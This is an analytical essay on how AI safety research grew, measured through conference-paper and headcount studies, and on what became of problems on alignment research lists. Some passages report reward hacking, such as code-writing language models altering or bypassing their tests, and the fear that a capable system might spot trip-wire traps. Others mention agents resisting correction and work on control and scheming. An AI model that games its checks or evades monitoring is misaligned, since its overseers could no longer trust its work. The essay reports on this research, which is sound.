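Publication counts show which areas grew as the field expanded. They cover thousands of researchers, many of whom may never have taken an alignment course, while fellowship records cover a few hundred people at a time.

Silva and Oduro made one of the largest recent counts, covering 69,290 papers from the main programs of ten conferences between 2020 and 2025. Four of the conferences are on machine learning, three on language processing, and three on AI ethics and society. A language model sorted the papers into safety, ethics, reliability and explanation, or general machine learning, using only their titles and abstracts. In unclear cases, it favored safety or ethics. This step left 8,374 candidates. Another version of the model then analyzed those abstracts in more detail, removed papers that treated safety or ethics as a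 side issue, and assigned each remaining paper a main topic. The final count was 2,182 safety papers and 4,226 ethics papers.

"Safety" here means aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable AI systems against misalignment, misuse, loss of control and catastrophe. The number of accepted safety papers grew from 34 in 2020 (0.5% of all accepted papers) to 1,282 in 2025 (6.4%). Most of the growth came after 2023, with the count rising from 160 that year to 580 in 2024.

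Silva and Oduro used an unrelated model to re-sort a sample of the papers, and both models assigned the same broad topic to 85% of them. Disagreement on that scale matters a lot for a topic with six papers but little for one with 400.

### Six papers, then eight

The mix of topics within safety also changed between 2020 and 2025. Interpretability and related work on understanding models fell from 55.9% of safety papers to 32.5%. Agent foundations, which Silva and Oduro say "almost disappeared", fell from 17.6% to 0.6%. Robustness, defense, capability control and threat modeling together rose from 18% to 60%. These groups cover red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses), training models to behave as intended, safeguards, and most evaluations.

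Multiplying the shares by each year's total gives a different impression.

| Topic group | Papers in 2020 | Papers in 2025 | Share of safety papers | Per 10,000 accepted papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability and understanding | 19 | 417 | 55.9% to 32.5% | 27 to 207 |
| Attacking or constraining models | 6 | about 770 | 18% to 60% | 9 to 381 |
| Agent foundations | 6 | 8 | 17.6% to 0.6% | 9 to 4 |
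| All safety papers | 34 | 1,282 | 100% | 49 to 636 |

Agent foundations went from six papers in 2020 to eight in 2025, while safety as a whole grew nearly fortyfold. Silva and Oduro count 37 papers in the area over all six years, which leaves 23 for 2021 to 2024, or about six a year, so the annual number hardly changed. If the people who wrote the six papers in 2020 had kept publishing at the same rate, their share of safety papers would still have dropped to about 0.5%.

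Agent foundations' share of safety papers fell, but its paper count stayed flat, so the falling share doesn't show that researchers abandoned the area. The conferences nearly tripled in size, however, and agent foundations lost about half its share of all accepted papers. Safety gained about 1,250 papers a year between 2020 and 2025, and only two of them were in agent foundations. At its 2020 share of safety papers, the area would have had about 226 papers in 2025. Courses and fellowships reach newcomers, so one would look for their influence in the field's growth, and agent foundations missed almost all of that growth.

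The starting share is also sensitive to small changes because there were only 34 papers in 2020, so each one accounts for about three percentage points. If the model had classified two of the six agent foundations papers under other areas, the area would have started at 12% instead of 18%. Silva and Oduro mark any year with fewer than 50 safety papers as unstable for this reason.

Interpretability's falling share of safety papers is also misleading because the area grew overall. Its share fell by more than 20 percentage points, but the number of interpretability papers grew about 22-fold and their share of all accepted papers rose nearly eightfold. These numbers can be used to support both the worry that interpretability attracts too many AI researchers and the worry that safety researchers are moving away from it.

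### How definitions change the trend

Some of the shift comes from the sorting rules. Silva and Oduro count attacks on language models as safety, but attacks on narrow image-recognition systems as reliability. If a research group attacked image classifiers in 2020 and chatbots in 2025, only its later papers would count as safety, even though the work was fairly similar. The rule for interpretability is looser because a paper that gives general insight into how models work counts as safety even if it studies a toy model. In 2020, when far fewer papers were about language models, interpretability papers probably qualified more easily than robustness papers. This would have raised interpretability's share at the start and exaggerated its later fall.

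Safety research grew much less dramatically under a broader definition. In *Brainrot*, Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026) searched for keywords in papers from leading machine learning and language conferences, using a definition of safety that includes hate speech, discrimination and factual errors. They found about 600 safety papers in 2022, or 9% of the total, and more than 2,000 in 2025, or about 12%. Silva and Oduro's count rose at least tenfold over the same three years, since they found only 126 safety papers in 2021 and 2022 combined. The two studies cover different sets of conferences, but the sets overlap too much to account for this gap. Research on harms from AI systems was already common in 2022, and the later surge was in research on the particular harms covered by Silva and Oduro's narrower definition.

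*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) also defines safety broadly, with search terms that include robustness, explainability, testing and validation. Roytburg and Miller searched 12 conferences for safety and ethics terms, then had a language model remove irrelevant papers, which left 6,442. Silva and Oduro found 4,317 of these papers in their own records and compared the labels. The labels matched for 81% of the papers that Roytburg and Miller called ethics, but for only 27% of those they called safety. Silva and Oduro put most of the rest under reliability or general machine learning.

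The gap is probably even wider in Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh's *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025). They searched two databases of mostly peer-reviewed research for AI papers with words beginning "safe", "robust" or "align", then read the results and narrowed them to 383 papers. The largest group was about noise and outliers, such as how to train an accurate classifier when some training labels are wrong. Silva and Oduro would generally call that reliability. The smallest group, "undesirable behavior", includes research on whether a system would accept correction, agents that rewrite their own code, and existential risk.

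Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh conclude that AI safety is a continuation of ordinary safety engineering and covers much more than the risk of human extinction. Their counts support this for the peer-reviewed literature up to November 2023, when their search ended. They acknowledge leaving out most preprints (papers posted online before peer review) and the forums where much of the debate about advanced AI takes place.

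### Work that conferences miss

A count of conference papers can leave out much of the work on a topic such as AI control. Silva and Oduro found two conference papers on control in six years, while Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025*, which includes preprints and blog posts, lists 22 items on control from a single year. Silva and Oduro excluded workshops, journals, preprints, company reports and the separate conference tracks for datasets and benchmarks, which probably include many evaluations. They also gave each paper one main topic, so a control paper built around red-teaming might count only as red-teaming.

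The review lists 222 entries on "black-box" methods, which mostly train, prompt or monitor a model without examining its internal workings. It lists 202 on interpretability, 183 on evaluations, 65 on theory, 62 on settings with several AI systems or groups of people, 25 on using AI to supervise or explain other AI, and 13 on designs meant to be safe from the start. An item can appear under several headings, so these totals may count it more than once.

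The review's compilers spent only about two hours on each entry. A commenter from AE Studio, whose work the review covers, reported that three titles listed for the company didn't exist, although the links beside them were correct. The commenter suspected a language model had made up the titles.

*AI safety field growth analysis 2025* counts people instead of papers. It estimates that about 600 people worked full-time on technical AI safety in 2025, up from 300 in 2022, and another 500 on non-technical work such as governance. The active organizations it classifies under interpretability have 122 people, those under evaluations 100, and those under agent foundations eight. However, each organization gets only one category, so all 40 people listed for Anthropic count as interpretability researchers. About a third of the total falls under "miscellaneous", and Apart Research appears twice.

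The table below compares the three counts. The conference figures cover all six years, and the review's shares are out of 772 listings.

| Count | Interpretability | Evaluations | Agent foundations and other theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conference papers, 2020–2025 (Silva and Oduro) | 36% | 5%, or 25% with red-teaming | 2% |
| Papers and posts, 2025 (*Shallow review*) | 26% | 16%, or 24% with red-teaming | 8% |
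| Full-time staff, 2025 (*Field growth analysis*) | 20% | 16% | 2% |

Interpretability makes up between a fifth and just over a third of the work in every count. Its 23% share of MATS fellows in winter 2024–25 falls within that range. Theory is small in all three counts, though its share is about four times as large when blog posts are included. These levels are better evidence of concentration than the trends are, because the same broad pattern appears across different ways of counting.

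According to the headcount, agent foundations is so small partly because MIRI closed its research. The analysis lists ten technical researchers at MIRI until 2024, when it records the research as closed and adds a MIRI advocacy team. Without that change, the area would have had 18 people instead of eight. Nothing in the figures connects MIRI's decision to a course or problem list.

The size of the whole field is just as uncertain. Commenting under the analysis, a technical safety researcher at a university objected that it measures the number of people at AI safety organizations and misses many academics who do similar work. Roytburg and Miller found 9,634 authors whose papers were all on the safety side of their broad definition. MATS's planned summer 2026 cohort of 120 would equal a fifth of a field of 600, but only about 1% of those authors. A fellowship could therefore have a large effect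 on the specialized organizations without visibly changing what appears at the main conferences.

### The divide between safety and ethics

Roytburg and Miller also studied co-authorship among the 4,564 authors with at least two papers and found that 83.1% of collaborations connected people on the same side. They take this as evidence of two communities that rarely mix.

That percentage seems to leave out the 51% of the 4,564 authors who had published work with keywords from both sides. Roytburg and Miller also report that 73.5% of safety researchers' collaborations were with other safety researchers, and 68.2% of ethics researchers' were with other ethics researchers. The three figures fit together exactly if one counts only collaborations between people who worked purely on one side. Random pairing among those people would have put about half of their collaborations within a side, so the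 divide between them is real, but it describes less than half of the people who publish regularly.

Roytburg and Miller's other evidence for a divide is weaker. The best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58% of the shortest chains of co-authors between safety and ethics researchers. When Roytburg and Miller shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, the figure was still 52.9%, so most of this concentration comes from the structure of the co-author network, regardless of the labels. Within five steps, 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs are connected, compared with 21.5% under shuffled labels. But only 15% of pairs of ethics researchers are connected within that distance, so on this measure ethics researchers are slightly closer to safety researchers than to each other.

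The two sides differ more clearly in what they study. Silva and Oduro found that 11% of safety abstracts mention harm to people or social groups, compared with 78% of ethics abstracts. Separate conferences alone don't explain this difference, because almost all safety papers and two-thirds of ethics papers appear at general machine learning and language conferences. Among the introductory courses compared earlier, only the two university courses had sessions on present-day harms. Newcomers who start with one of the other courses probably learn the safety side's questions first.

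### Neglected by what standard?

Several of these studies say that important areas get too little work, but they disagree about which ones.

In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) judge research against the harms of products already in use, and treat lawsuits as a guide to which harms matter. They studied 9,439 generative AI papers from five companies and six American universities, and classified 1,178 as safety or reliability research. The companies increasingly concentrated on alignment and on testing models before release. Only 4% of the companies' generative AI papers, and 6% of the universities', covered areas such as medicine, finance, misinformation, persuasion and copyright. After adjusting for shared authorship, Strauss and colleagues counted six company papers and 16 university papers on persuasion, flattery and similar behavior, and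 none on addiction.

Those percentages are shares of all generative AI papers, most of which aren't about any risk, so they would be low even if safety researchers gave these areas a lot of attention. Some of the searches were also narrow. The one for medical papers used terms such as "hospital", "health insurance" and "clinician", and could have missed a paper about patients or diagnosis. Strauss and colleagues blame commercial incentives and a preoccupation with existential risk. They also point out that companies now keep more of their findings private, so a count of published papers can't show whether the companies neglect these harms or study them without publishing.

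Chalkidis and Søgaard are concerned about people losing skills or becoming dependent on chatbots. They argue that the public shares this concern and that a growing number of studies link these risks to heavy use of AI. They found ten papers on cognitive and mental health among roughly 18,000 conference papers in 2025. They suggest five reasons for the small number, including regulation, commercial incentives and a preference for problems that are easy to measure, but say these rest heavily on their own perception. They also say that researchers elsewhere have given these risks considerable attention. Psychologists and doctors don't usually publish at machine learning conferences, so the people who build AI systems may be neglecting a topic that other scientists are studying.

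Silva and Oduro argue that safety research can't protect everyone while it ignores racism against Black people. None of the 2,182 papers they classed as safety names Black communities in its abstract, and only eight mention race at all. They acknowledge that part of this gap comes from their definitions, which class most work on social bias as ethics. So they also checked how papers in any category describe racial harm. Of the 254 papers that focus on race, three describe the harm in the language of safety.

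The number of ethics papers that focus on race grew from 17 in 2020 to 69 in 2025. Their share of ethics research held steady and their share of all accepted papers rose slightly, but they fell far behind safety papers. As with agent foundations, whether the area looks stable or left behind depends on what it is compared with.

The same data also support the opposite complaint, that catastrophic risks get too little attention. AI control, scheming and deception, tests for dangerous capabilities, and biological risks together account for only 28 safety papers, or 1.3%. Silva and Oduro point out that these are the risks researchers cite to explain why the field matters.

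| Source | What gets too little work | Count | Standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strauss and colleagues | Harms from AI products in use | 4% of company papers and 6% of university papers | Harm already occurring, including harm that leads to lawsuits |
| Chalkidis and Søgaard | Loss of skills, addiction | 10 of about 18,000 papers in 2025 | Public concern and studies of heavy users |
| Silva and Oduro | Harm to Black communities | Named in none of 2,182 safety papers | Documented harm to people |
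| Silva and Oduro | Catastrophic risks | 28 of 2,182 safety papers | The field's own stated reasons for concern |
| Roytburg and Miller | Work that combines safety and ethics | 609 of 6,442 papers | The view that each side needs the other |
| Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh | Real-world tests of robots and other physical systems | "Relatively limited" | Potential for real-world impact |

Neglect can also be judged against a list of open problems. The website *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* matches research agendas to core alignment problems that one researcher listed in 2023. It finds 24 agendas that could help with the difficulty of specifying human values, but only six that could help with the problem that a system pursuing a goal has reasons to resist correction. The difference suggests neglect only if the two problems are about equally important and equally likely to benefit from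 more work.

None of these counts measures how much another researcher would add, which determined the best split in the example of thirty researchers and two problems. Ten papers may be far too few for a serious and tractable problem, or plenty for one that nobody knows how to make progress on. But when a count is close to zero, the next paper is at least unlikely to repeat earlier work.

### Looking for the effect of a list or course

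Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh's yearly totals start to climb in 2016, the year "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" appeared. They attribute the growth partly to the spread of deep learning, which would have led to more papers on noisy data and attacks on classifiers even without "Concrete Problems." Their search method also slightly favors finding a connection to that paper, because it was one of 11 from which they followed citations to find more research. However, the citations from all 11 supplied only 117 of the 2,783 papers they screened.

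The effect of training programs is somewhat easier to test. AGI Safety Fundamentals and MATS both began in 2021, and the number of safety papers at conferences jumped in 2024. The programs could explain the jump if newcomers needed about three years to learn the field and find positions, but the release of ChatGPT in late 2022 fits the timing at least as well. *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (Khanbayov and Kurban, 2026) counts fewer than 340 papers on language models a year at five large conferences through 2022, then 944 in 2023 and 3,720 in 2025.

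The growth in language model research doesn't fully explain the growth in safety research. Between 2023 and 2025, papers about language models roughly quadrupled, while the safety papers Silva and Oduro counted grew eightfold, to 1,282. If safety papers had grown only as fast as language model papers, there would have been about 630 in 2025. This comparison is rough because the two studies cover different conferences. Training programs may explain some of the extra growth, but so may new funding, public alarm after ChatGPT, and researchers who began to describe their existing work as safety.

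The mix of topics is more informative than the total. Most introductory courses since 2022 have included a separate session on interpretability, and interpretability papers multiplied. But red-teaming and robustness also grew to a quarter of all safety papers, and BlueDot Impact's course had no session on robustness until June 2024. By then, conferences had already accepted some of that year's 580 safety papers, so the session came too late to have started that growth.

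The same course had dropped agent foundations by March 2024, with no visible effect on publication counts. The area had about six papers a year beforehand and eight in 2025. An effect would be hard to detect in counts this small, since an area that averages six papers a year could have three or nine in a given year by chance. Anyone the 2024 course steered away from the topic might not have published until later anyway.

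Khanbayov and Kurban found that major AI topics often stay marginal for years and then surge within one to three years. Papers on diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise, rose from about 128 in 2022 to 2,101 in 2025, after an influential technical paper in 2020. A surge that follows a problem list may likewise be due to a technical paper rather than the list.

Khanbayov and Kurban also tested whether early publication trends could predict these surges. Of the topics with their warning signs, 27% went on to surge, compared with 13.5% of all topics. A list of topics chosen only by those signs would therefore have included about twice as many that surged as a random list of the same length, even if nobody read it.

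Lists have had a clearer effect on how researchers count papers. Silva and Oduro adapted their safety topics from Anthropic's recommended research directions and the first Singapore Consensus. Roytburg and Miller took many of their search terms from surveys built around the five problems in "Concrete Problems". A paper on a problem that no list mentions would probably be counted under the closest familiar topic, or not counted as safety research at all. Researchers can use these counts to see that a listed problem gets few papers, but the counts are poorly suited to finding a problem that every list omits.

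## What happened to the problems on alignment lists

Publication counts can't separate a list's effect from everything else that happened in the same years. Tracing individual problems from before the list appeared comes closer to isolating that effect. Citations are a poor substitute because researchers can cite a list without working on any of its problems, or solve a listed problem without having read the list.

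### Five problems for a cleaning robot

Six researchers at Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) in June 2016. In the announcement on Google's research blog, *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*, Olah (2016) wrote that most earlier discussion had been "very hypothetical and speculative" and that safety concerns needed a basis in real machine learning research. The researchers therefore chose five problems they considered "ready for experimentation today". All five concern accidents, in which a designer has a task in mind but the system does something harmful and unexpected. The running example is an office-cleaning robot.

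| Problem | Example | What happened later |
|---|---|---|
| Negative side effects | The robot knocks over a vase because that is faster | Several years of work, then a decline |
| Reward hacking | Rewarded for seeing no mess, it closes its eyes | Grew, and now mostly concerns language models |
| Scalable oversight | It can't ask about every item before throwing it away | Grew, but changed meaning |
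| Safe exploration | It tries putting a wet mop in an electrical outlet | Faded within alignment |
| Distributional shift | Habits learned in an office are dangerous in a factory | Continued as a large field that predates the list |

Amodei and colleagues found less earlier work on side effects and reward hacking than on exploration and distributional shift, so their list had more room to make a difference on the first two problems. The obvious fix for side effects is to penalize a robot for any change to its surroundings, but an office robot trained this way would also stop people from changing anything. Amodei and colleagues suggested instead comparing the outcome with what would have happened if the robot had done nothing. They pointed out that this is also flawed because doing nothing can cause damage, as when a robot carrying a heavy box suddenly stops.

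Alex Turner developed the comparison into a method called attainable utility preservation. In simplified form, the robot receives

R(s, a) − λ Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

where R is the ordinary reward for action a in situation s, and ∅ means doing nothing. Qᵢ measures how well the robot could still achieve some other goal i, and λ sets the size of the penalty. Breaking the vase costs the robot reward because it can no longer do well at goals that need an intact vase. Nobody has to write a rule about vases.

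On the podcast AXRP (2021), Turner agreed that this work belonged to a research program on minimizing side effects. In an online question, *Best reasons for pessimism about impact measures*, he quoted Oliver Habryka's explanation of a grant for Turner's own research. Habryka thought such work "very unlikely to result in much concrete progress" on the core problems of alignment, and said the grant endorsed Turner's way of working, not his topic. Turner later stopped working on the topic. He had expected advanced AI to come through robotics and reinforcement learning, but it came through language models. Another researcher who left the topic thought it had been useful mainly for clearing up confusion.

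It's hard to show that the list started this work. Amodei and colleagues mention earlier informal discussion of "low impact agents". That same summer, Taylor and colleagues (2016) at MIRI included impact measures among the eight topics in their own agenda. Someone who took up side effects in 2018 could have got the idea from either list or from the discussion before them.

Reward hacking grew for a different reason. Amodei and colleagues already had examples, including an evolutionary algorithm that was supposed to design a clock circuit but instead produced one that picked up radio signals from a nearby computer. They expected the problem to become more common as AI agents became more complex, and it did. Language models that write code sometimes alter or bypass the tests meant to check it. Developers would have had to study this even if nobody had listed it in 2016. Some of the remedies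 they suggested have lasted. One was to plant deliberate weaknesses as "trip wires" and watch whether the system exploited them, though they warned that a capable system might recognize the trap. Researchers who test models for bad behavior now use similar traps and have the same worry.

The meaning of "scalable oversight" has changed since 2016. The problem then was that a person could judge a robot's work by inspecting it for a few hours, but nobody had time to do that for every training example. Amodei and colleagues proposed training systems that see their reward only occasionally but have to perform well all the time. Their test case was an agent that learns an Atari game from a few true rewards and otherwise reads the score on the screen. Today the term mostly refers to tasks that people can't easily check even with plenty of time. Counting all current work on scalable oversight as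 work on the 2016 problem would make the list look more influential than it was.

The most clearly successful part of the original proposal was training one model to predict human judgments and using its predictions to reward another. Two of the list's authors, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, published an influential version with colleagues in 2017, and companies later used the approach to train chatbots. But the list's discussion of the topic drew heavily on an essay that one of its authors had already written, and it described work that some of them were about to do themselves.

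Other evidence on timing supports the same conclusion. On the day the list appeared, OpenAI's *Concrete AI safety problems* (2016) reported that some of the problems were already being built into OpenAI Gym, its collection of test environments for reinforcement learning. Interpretability, the list's biggest omission, was only a bullet point in the 2016 paper, as Hase and Shen point out. It later became one of the largest areas of alignment research, with Olah as one of its leaders. Amodei and Olah also co-founded Anthropic, which hires people to work on several of the list's topics, so the authors' later influence is hard to separate from the list's.

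### Three thousand citations

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* had 3,661 citations on Google Scholar, according to a blog post that borrows its title. Many of the citing papers must work on none of its five problems. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) cites the list for its definition of the field and describes it as having set AI safety's "early technical agenda". Hase and Shen cite it as background for a post on interpretability. Citations like these show that the list influenced how people describe AI safety, but any effect on what they study is harder to establish.

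Other papers cite the list to criticize it. Raji and Dobbe (2024), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, compare three of the five problems with failures of real systems. For safe exploration they chose self-driving cars, which companies were improving with data from public roads. In 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, while the operator was looking at a phone. Uber's managers had a way to review operators' behavior but rarely used it, and federal investigators criticized the company's safety culture, so the crash was more than a technical problem of a system learning without supervision. In a fatal Tesla crash in 2016, the driver could have overridden the autopilot but relied on it too much to react.

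For scalable oversight, Raji and Dobbe discuss an IBM Watson system that was supposed to advise doctors on cancer treatment. The M. D. Anderson Cancer Center in Houston spent $62 million on it over five years. Privacy laws blocked access to patient records, so the system learned from guidelines and journal articles instead. Doctors revised their lung cancer guidelines after regulators approved a new drug on the basis of 55 patients, but only four of those patients had lung cancer, too few to change Watson's recommendations.

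The two car crashes are good evidence that a working safeguard can fail because of the company or person using it. The example for side effects is weaker. Netflix released viewing records for a contest to improve its recommendations, and customers sued over privacy. Raji and Dobbe describe this as a company trading privacy for accuracy, but Amodei and colleagues had limited their list to unintended harm and explicitly left privacy to others. Raji and Dobbe also chose cases to fit each problem, so their paper, which they call an initial investigation, can't show how often accidents have organizational causes.

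Still, the crashes involved a kind of failure that a researcher who started from the 2016 list would be slow to notice. The list sorts problems by where a system's design goes wrong, so it has no obvious place for a manager who ignores safety reports. Dobbe (2025) later made a similar criticism of the International AI Safety Report in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, so he evidently thought the gap remained.

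### Two hundred problems for beginners

Neel Nanda wrote "200 Concrete Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability", published in December 2022, mainly for people entering the field. He said he focused on problems where he thought progress would be easiest and left out many important directions that were less concrete. He graded the problems from A, which a beginner with some preparation might finish in a few days to two weeks, to D, which was exciting but only a rough idea. He also provided tutorials and a free code library. In the model by Bergstrom and colleagues, resources like these lower the fixed effort of entering a race.

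Jay Bailey turned the list into a public spreadsheet. In *Spreadsheet for 200 Concrete Problems In Interpretability*, he says he wanted to help readers browse the problems, avoid duplicating work and find collaborators. A later web version has the same title as a 2025 paper discussed below, *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*. It has 339 entries instead of 200, with 233 graded A or B, the two levels Nanda considered approachable for beginners, and only 15 graded D.

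The spreadsheet let people bet on the list's progress. Manifold's *By 2025, percent of 200 Concrete Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability solved?* (2023) was a small play-money prediction market. When it opened in July 2023, 12 problems had listed work. By January 1, 2025, 29 did, and the market paid out at 14%. It had earlier stood at 23%, so traders had expected faster progress. Even 14% is generous, because a problem counted as "solved" if anyone had listed work on it, however partial, and 29 out of 339 entries would be only 9%.

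In September 2025, about 18 of the first 98 entries in the *200 Concrete Problems In Interpretability Spreadsheet* listed work on the problem. Another eight or so listed only the name of someone who wanted to try it, and around 70 listed neither. At least seven of the 13 problems that Nanda graded A, the easiest grade, had listed work, compared with 11 of the other 85.

The share of problems with listed work also varied by subject. Ten of the 33 problems on algorithmic tasks, such as how a small network sorts a list, had listed work, compared with six of the 38 on circuits (groups of components that carry out a particular task) in real language models and none of the 23 on toy language models. Nanda had described the algorithmic problems as cleaner and easier, because researchers know the right answer in advance, but also as less useful. We would expect this pattern from the thirty-researcher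 example, since people avoid problems whose solutions are hard to recognize. However, volunteers had to report their own work, so people may have worked on some of the problems with blank entries.

Some of the work recorded on the list clearly came from it. One person signed up to study how models close brackets as a project for BlueDot Impact's course, and another planned a bachelor's thesis on a problem about a model trained on the board game Othello. Other entries link to papers that somebody matched to a problem afterwards. One is annotated only with "may tackle the problem", and whoever wrote it may never have seen the list.

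Nanda also drew heavily on research that was already under way. One group of problems extends a 2022 paper on how GPT-2 predicts which name comes next in a sentence, and another builds on his own study of how a small network learns modular addition. In one entry, he suggests building on Arthur Conmy's existing work on finding circuits automatically. In another, he asks whether GPT-3 could identify the pattern in the texts that most activate a neuron. In May 2023, five months after the list came out, OpenAI published a system in which GPT-4 wrote explanations of GPT-2's neurons. OpenAI had probably started a project of that size before Nanda posted the question, or would have started it anyway.

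So the list mostly followed the field's interests, although it may have brought more people into the field. Nanda told readers that a failed project was still a success if they gained skills from it, so counting solved problems leaves out most of what he was trying to do. Apollo Research, which published its own list of interpretability projects in 2024, said that earlier lists such as Nanda's had been "very useful for people breaking into the field". If that is right, the effect would show up in people's careers, including those of applicants to Nanda's MATS stream, but the spreadsheet doesn't record careers.

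### The rise and reassessment of sparse autoencoders

In July 2024 Nanda added a notice to the list saying that it was fairly out of date and that he no longer recommended it as a reliable source of problems. For example, it didn't mention sparse autoencoders, which he thought were one of the more interesting areas at the time.

A single neuron in a language model often responds to several unrelated things. One explanation, called superposition, is that the model represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept a pattern spread across many of them. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that tries to recover these patterns. It takes the activity x of one part of the model and turns it into a much longer list of numbers, f, none of them negative. It then tries to rebuild the original activity from f. Training minimizes

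‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ

where x̂ is the rebuilt activity. The first term penalizes mistakes in rebuilding x. The second penalizes large totals in f, which pushes most of the numbers to zero. If this works, any given text activates only a few entries in f, and each entry stands for something a person can recognize, such as a topic or a programming language.

Nanda's list had 45 entries on superposition and related puzzles, including several on how to get rid of superposition. He had identified the problem but not sparse autoencoders, the method that soon dominated attempts to solve it. Lee Sharkey and colleagues published an early report on using them for this purpose in the same month as his list. Results from Anthropic and others made the method popular in late 2023.

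Lists then caught up quickly. Apollo Research's 2024 list opened with a long section on sparse autoencoders and related methods. The team had been deciding what to work on next and had more ideas than it could pursue, so it published them. Some concerned transcoders, which imitate what a layer of the model computes instead of rebuilding its activity, and for these Apollo cited a paper from June 2024. The list was up to date because it followed recent papers closely, so it can't have been what made the method popular.

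A list can keep attracting newcomers to problems after its author has stopped recommending them. Among the first 98 entries in Nanda's spreadsheet, at least five people signed up for problems after he posted his notice, the latest in May 2025. They may not have seen the notice, or they may have been happy to practice on an old problem.

In March 2025, eight months after the notice, the interpretability team Nanda leads at Google DeepMind reported that it was giving lower priority to fundamental research on sparse autoencoders, the method that had made his list look outdated. The team had tested whether sparse autoencoders could help detect harmful intent in users' requests. A simple classifier trained directly on the model's activity did better than one trained on the autoencoder's features, especially on requests unlike those in the training data.

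The DeepMind test is good evidence about tasks where researchers already know what they're looking for, since they can then train a classifier for it. It is weaker evidence about exploring a model when nobody knows which concepts matter, which is partly why people were attracted to sparse autoencoders. Other teams continued with related methods. In 2025, Anthropic used transcoders to trace the steps a model takes to reach an answer, which is close to one of the uses Apollo had suggested. In November 2025, Gao and colleagues at OpenAI tried to make language models easier to understand from the start by training them with only about one connection in a thousand active. The circuits they found were roughly 16 times smaller than usual.

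By 2026, some researchers were returning to individual neurons. In January, Arora and colleagues found that for many tasks, they could explain a model's behavior with about as few neurons as sparse autoencoder features, so researchers may not need to train an autoencoder for those tasks. This makes part of Nanda's list look less dated than it did in 2024. Its largest category has 63 entries, many of which involve finding and testing neurons that respond to particular features of text. These questions may be worth revisiting, though with better models and tools than the old, small ones he recommended.

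Researchers had changed their minds about the method at least twice in four years. A student who chose a problem from the newest list in 2024 could have seen it fall out of favor before finishing a thesis, while one who ignored the trend and kept studying neurons might have ended up better off, though neither could have known this when choosing.

### Twenty-nine authors and a funder

Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) tried to describe the whole field's open questions, rather than one researcher's favorites, in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*. Apollo Research wrote the paper on behalf of Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic funder, by combining the views of 29 authors, including Nanda and Conmy. It includes a warning that its contents don't necessarily reflect any one author's views. The journal version came out in September 2025.

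Sharkey and colleagues mostly list unresolved questions about how to do the research, whereas Nanda's problems are mostly experiments. They divide the study of a network into three steps: breaking it into parts, describing what the parts do, and checking that the descriptions are right. They review the weaknesses of current methods at each step. Later sections of their paper cover uses of interpretability, such as monitoring a model for dangerous reasoning or predicting what it will do in new situations, and social questions, such as how technical progress could help with AI policy.

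Broad questions stay relevant for longer than small, specific problems, but they make it much harder to say whether a list succeeded. A beginner can find out in two weeks how a small network sorts a list, and Bailey can then mark the problem as worked on. Ten papers could address the question of how best to divide a network into parts and still not settle it. Almost any new interpretability paper could cite Sharkey and colleagues for one of their questions, even if it would have been written anyway.

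Even the broad questions contain assumptions that can become outdated. Sharkey and colleagues argue that networks "do not naturally decompose" into components such as individual neurons, because neurons respond to unrelated things. Arora's result a year later suggests that neurons are a better starting point than the paper implies, though it doesn't refute the argument.

The paper probably didn't prompt the reassessment of sparse autoencoders either. Both more likely drew on the same doubts among the same people, since Nanda and Conmy worked at DeepMind while contributing to the paper. The paper does discuss sparse autoencoders at length, along with the weak theoretical foundations of current methods for dividing up a network. But DeepMind published its results only two months later, and its experiments must have taken some time.

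On this evidence, the 2025 list also followed the field, which was partly the point of asking 29 researchers. Its clearest chance to lead the field is through grants. A funder that asks a field what it should work on can use the answer to decide what to fund, which would influence researchers who never read the paper.

### MIRI's problems after MIRI

Unlike the other lists, MIRI's 2014 agenda didn't aim for easy progress. Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein asked what one would have to understand to build a highly capable AI safely, even if nobody yet knew how to run an experiment on it. Their questions included how an agent can reason about a world that contains it, how it should make decisions, and how to build a system that doesn't resist correction. They also asked how an agent can be reasonably uncertain about mathematical facts. For example, nobody knows the trillion-trillionth digit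 of π, but ordinary probability theory assumes that a perfect reasoner already would.

The last question led to the agenda's best-known result. In 2016 Scott Garrabrant and colleagues at MIRI published logical induction, a procedure for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or disproved them. They showed that no efficient strategy for betting against its probabilities could make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. The procedure is far too slow to use in practice, but it gave researchers an exact standard for reasoning well about unproved statements.

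MIRI broadened its approach that year. In the second agenda, Taylor and colleagues focused on machine learning but kept MIRI's preference for very strong guarantees, such as a system making "zero significant mistakes" after a certain period. Their first topic was how to train a system to notice when its training data don't determine the right answer. This is close to distributional shift, one of the "Concrete Problems". But for that problem, Amodei and colleagues suggested experiments that a machine learning student could start right away, and did not ask for a guarantee.

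Two years later, MIRI moved much of its effort to new research that it kept private, and in 2020 it said this had not gone well. In 2024 it made policy and public communication its main work, and its agent foundations researchers left. Their departure removed more than half of the area's staff in the headcount discussed earlier.

Of the four lists, the 2014 agenda most plausibly led research. Later work addressed its questions directly, and much of that work would probably not have happened in machine learning departments. But most of it came from MIRI's own staff, who were paid to do it. The agenda described MIRI's plans and attracted few people outside MIRI and the community around it. When MIRI changed course, no other organization employed enough people to take over the work.

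Work on these problems continued. Infra-Bayesianism, which Larsen might have studied without MATS, carries on some of it. Researchers also still study how to keep AI systems open to correction, now often through experiments on language models. A small but steady number of agent foundations papers at conferences suggests that a small group kept working on the subject without a large employer.

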